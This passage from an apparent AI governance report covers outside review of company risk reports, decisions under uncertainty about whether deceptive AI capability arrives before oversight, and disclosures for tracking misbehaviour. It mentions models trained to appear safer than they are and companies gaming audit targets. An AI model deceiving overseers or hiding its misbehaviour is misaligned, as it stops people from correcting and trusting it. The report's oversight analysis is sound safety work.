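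Companies also have a stake in the result when they assess themselves. Outside review helps, but its value depends largely on its terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic requested no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, but they expected future reviews to have different terms. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside four companies, METR disclosed whether redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions.

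Outside assessors can also give in to pressure. The AI Futures Project admits that companies would try to persuade assessors that their AIs were safe, and that a government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked. Cheating on compute shares would be easier to prove. It would therefore be reasonable to start with compute rules and add a risk cap once several assessors have a record of independent estimates.

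### Deciding when the order is only bounded

A company may have to decide whether to wait or go ahead while knowing only a range for the order probability. The forecaster's timelines in the previous section implied a 35% to 55% chance that deceptive capability would come first by the end of 2030. Suppose waiting causes a loss of 10 units and prevents the loss that would follow if deceptive capability came first.

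| Loss if deceptive capability comes first | Expected loss from going ahead at 35% | Expected loss from going ahead at 55% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.25 | 8.25 | Go ahead |
| 25 | 8.75 | 13.75 | Depends on the true chance |
| 40 | 14 | 22 | Wait |

In the first and last rows, the company can decide without knowing how the two times depend on each other. When the loss is above about 29, waiting is better even at the favourable end of the range. People who think an AI catastrophe would be vastly worse than a delay can therefore favour waiting without a precise order probability.

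In the middle row, the company should compare what it could lose by going ahead with what it could lose by waiting. At the unfavourable end, going ahead would be 3.75 units worse than waiting. At the favourable end, waiting would be only 1.25 units worse than going ahead, so waiting risks the smaller loss.

This rule can be too cautious if the range is very wide. With constant hazards of 0.2 for oversight and 0.3 for deceptive capability, the chance that deceptive capability comes first could be anything from 15% to 100%. A company that looked only at the unfavourable end would wait whenever the loss was even slightly larger than the cost. But the chance is 100% only if oversight comes later in every possible world. The company can rule out such extremes if it has reasons to, but it should publish those reasons because the decision may depend on them.

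Better evidence about safety productivity can also reduce how much customers lose to caution. Gan's regulator has to keep its promises at every level of safety productivity it can't rule out. In the scenario, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services under a policy that still works if productivity is about a third below the assumed level. If the regulator knew that productivity was at the assumed level, they could lose as little as 4.1% under a policy of the same general kind.

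### What companies should publish

Outsiders need dates to estimate how far oversight lags behind misbehaviour. The register described earlier would supply most of these dates, and companies could add their test schedules and forecasts.

| What to publish | What outsiders could estimate |
|---|---|
| The last test that didn't find a misbehaviour, and the first that did | When it probably began |
| The date on which a countermeasure first passed its test | How long the company takes to respond |
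| Every open case and its age | How much the closed cases understate the usual delay |
| Results of new audits on stored older models | How much the earlier audits missed |
| The dates of tests and the margin below each threshold | Whether a model could cross a threshold unnoticed |
| Forecasts with dates and probabilities | Whether to trust the company's expectations |

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies also track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. They consider evaluations and staff surveys the easiest ways to start. To track oversight, a company could record how its researchers spend their time, what its AI systems have permission to do, and when it uses AI for high-stakes decisions. The AI Futures Project would also have companies record how they divide their compute and whether they trained their models to appear safer than they are.

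Some of this is commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect it confidentially and publish totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect individual companies, but readers couldn't tell which ones had left serious cases open. Companies have less reason to withhold the date a countermeasure passed its test than details of their training methods, because the date would do little to help a rival build a stronger model.

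Companies should be careful about turning these figures into targets. A company that promised to halve the number of misbehaviours it found could meet the target by looking less hard. It would do better to commit to a fixed programme of audits, with outsiders choosing some of the tests, and to a limit on how long serious cases can stay open. For example, it could promise not to train a more capable model while any serious case has gone more than six months without a tested countermeasure.
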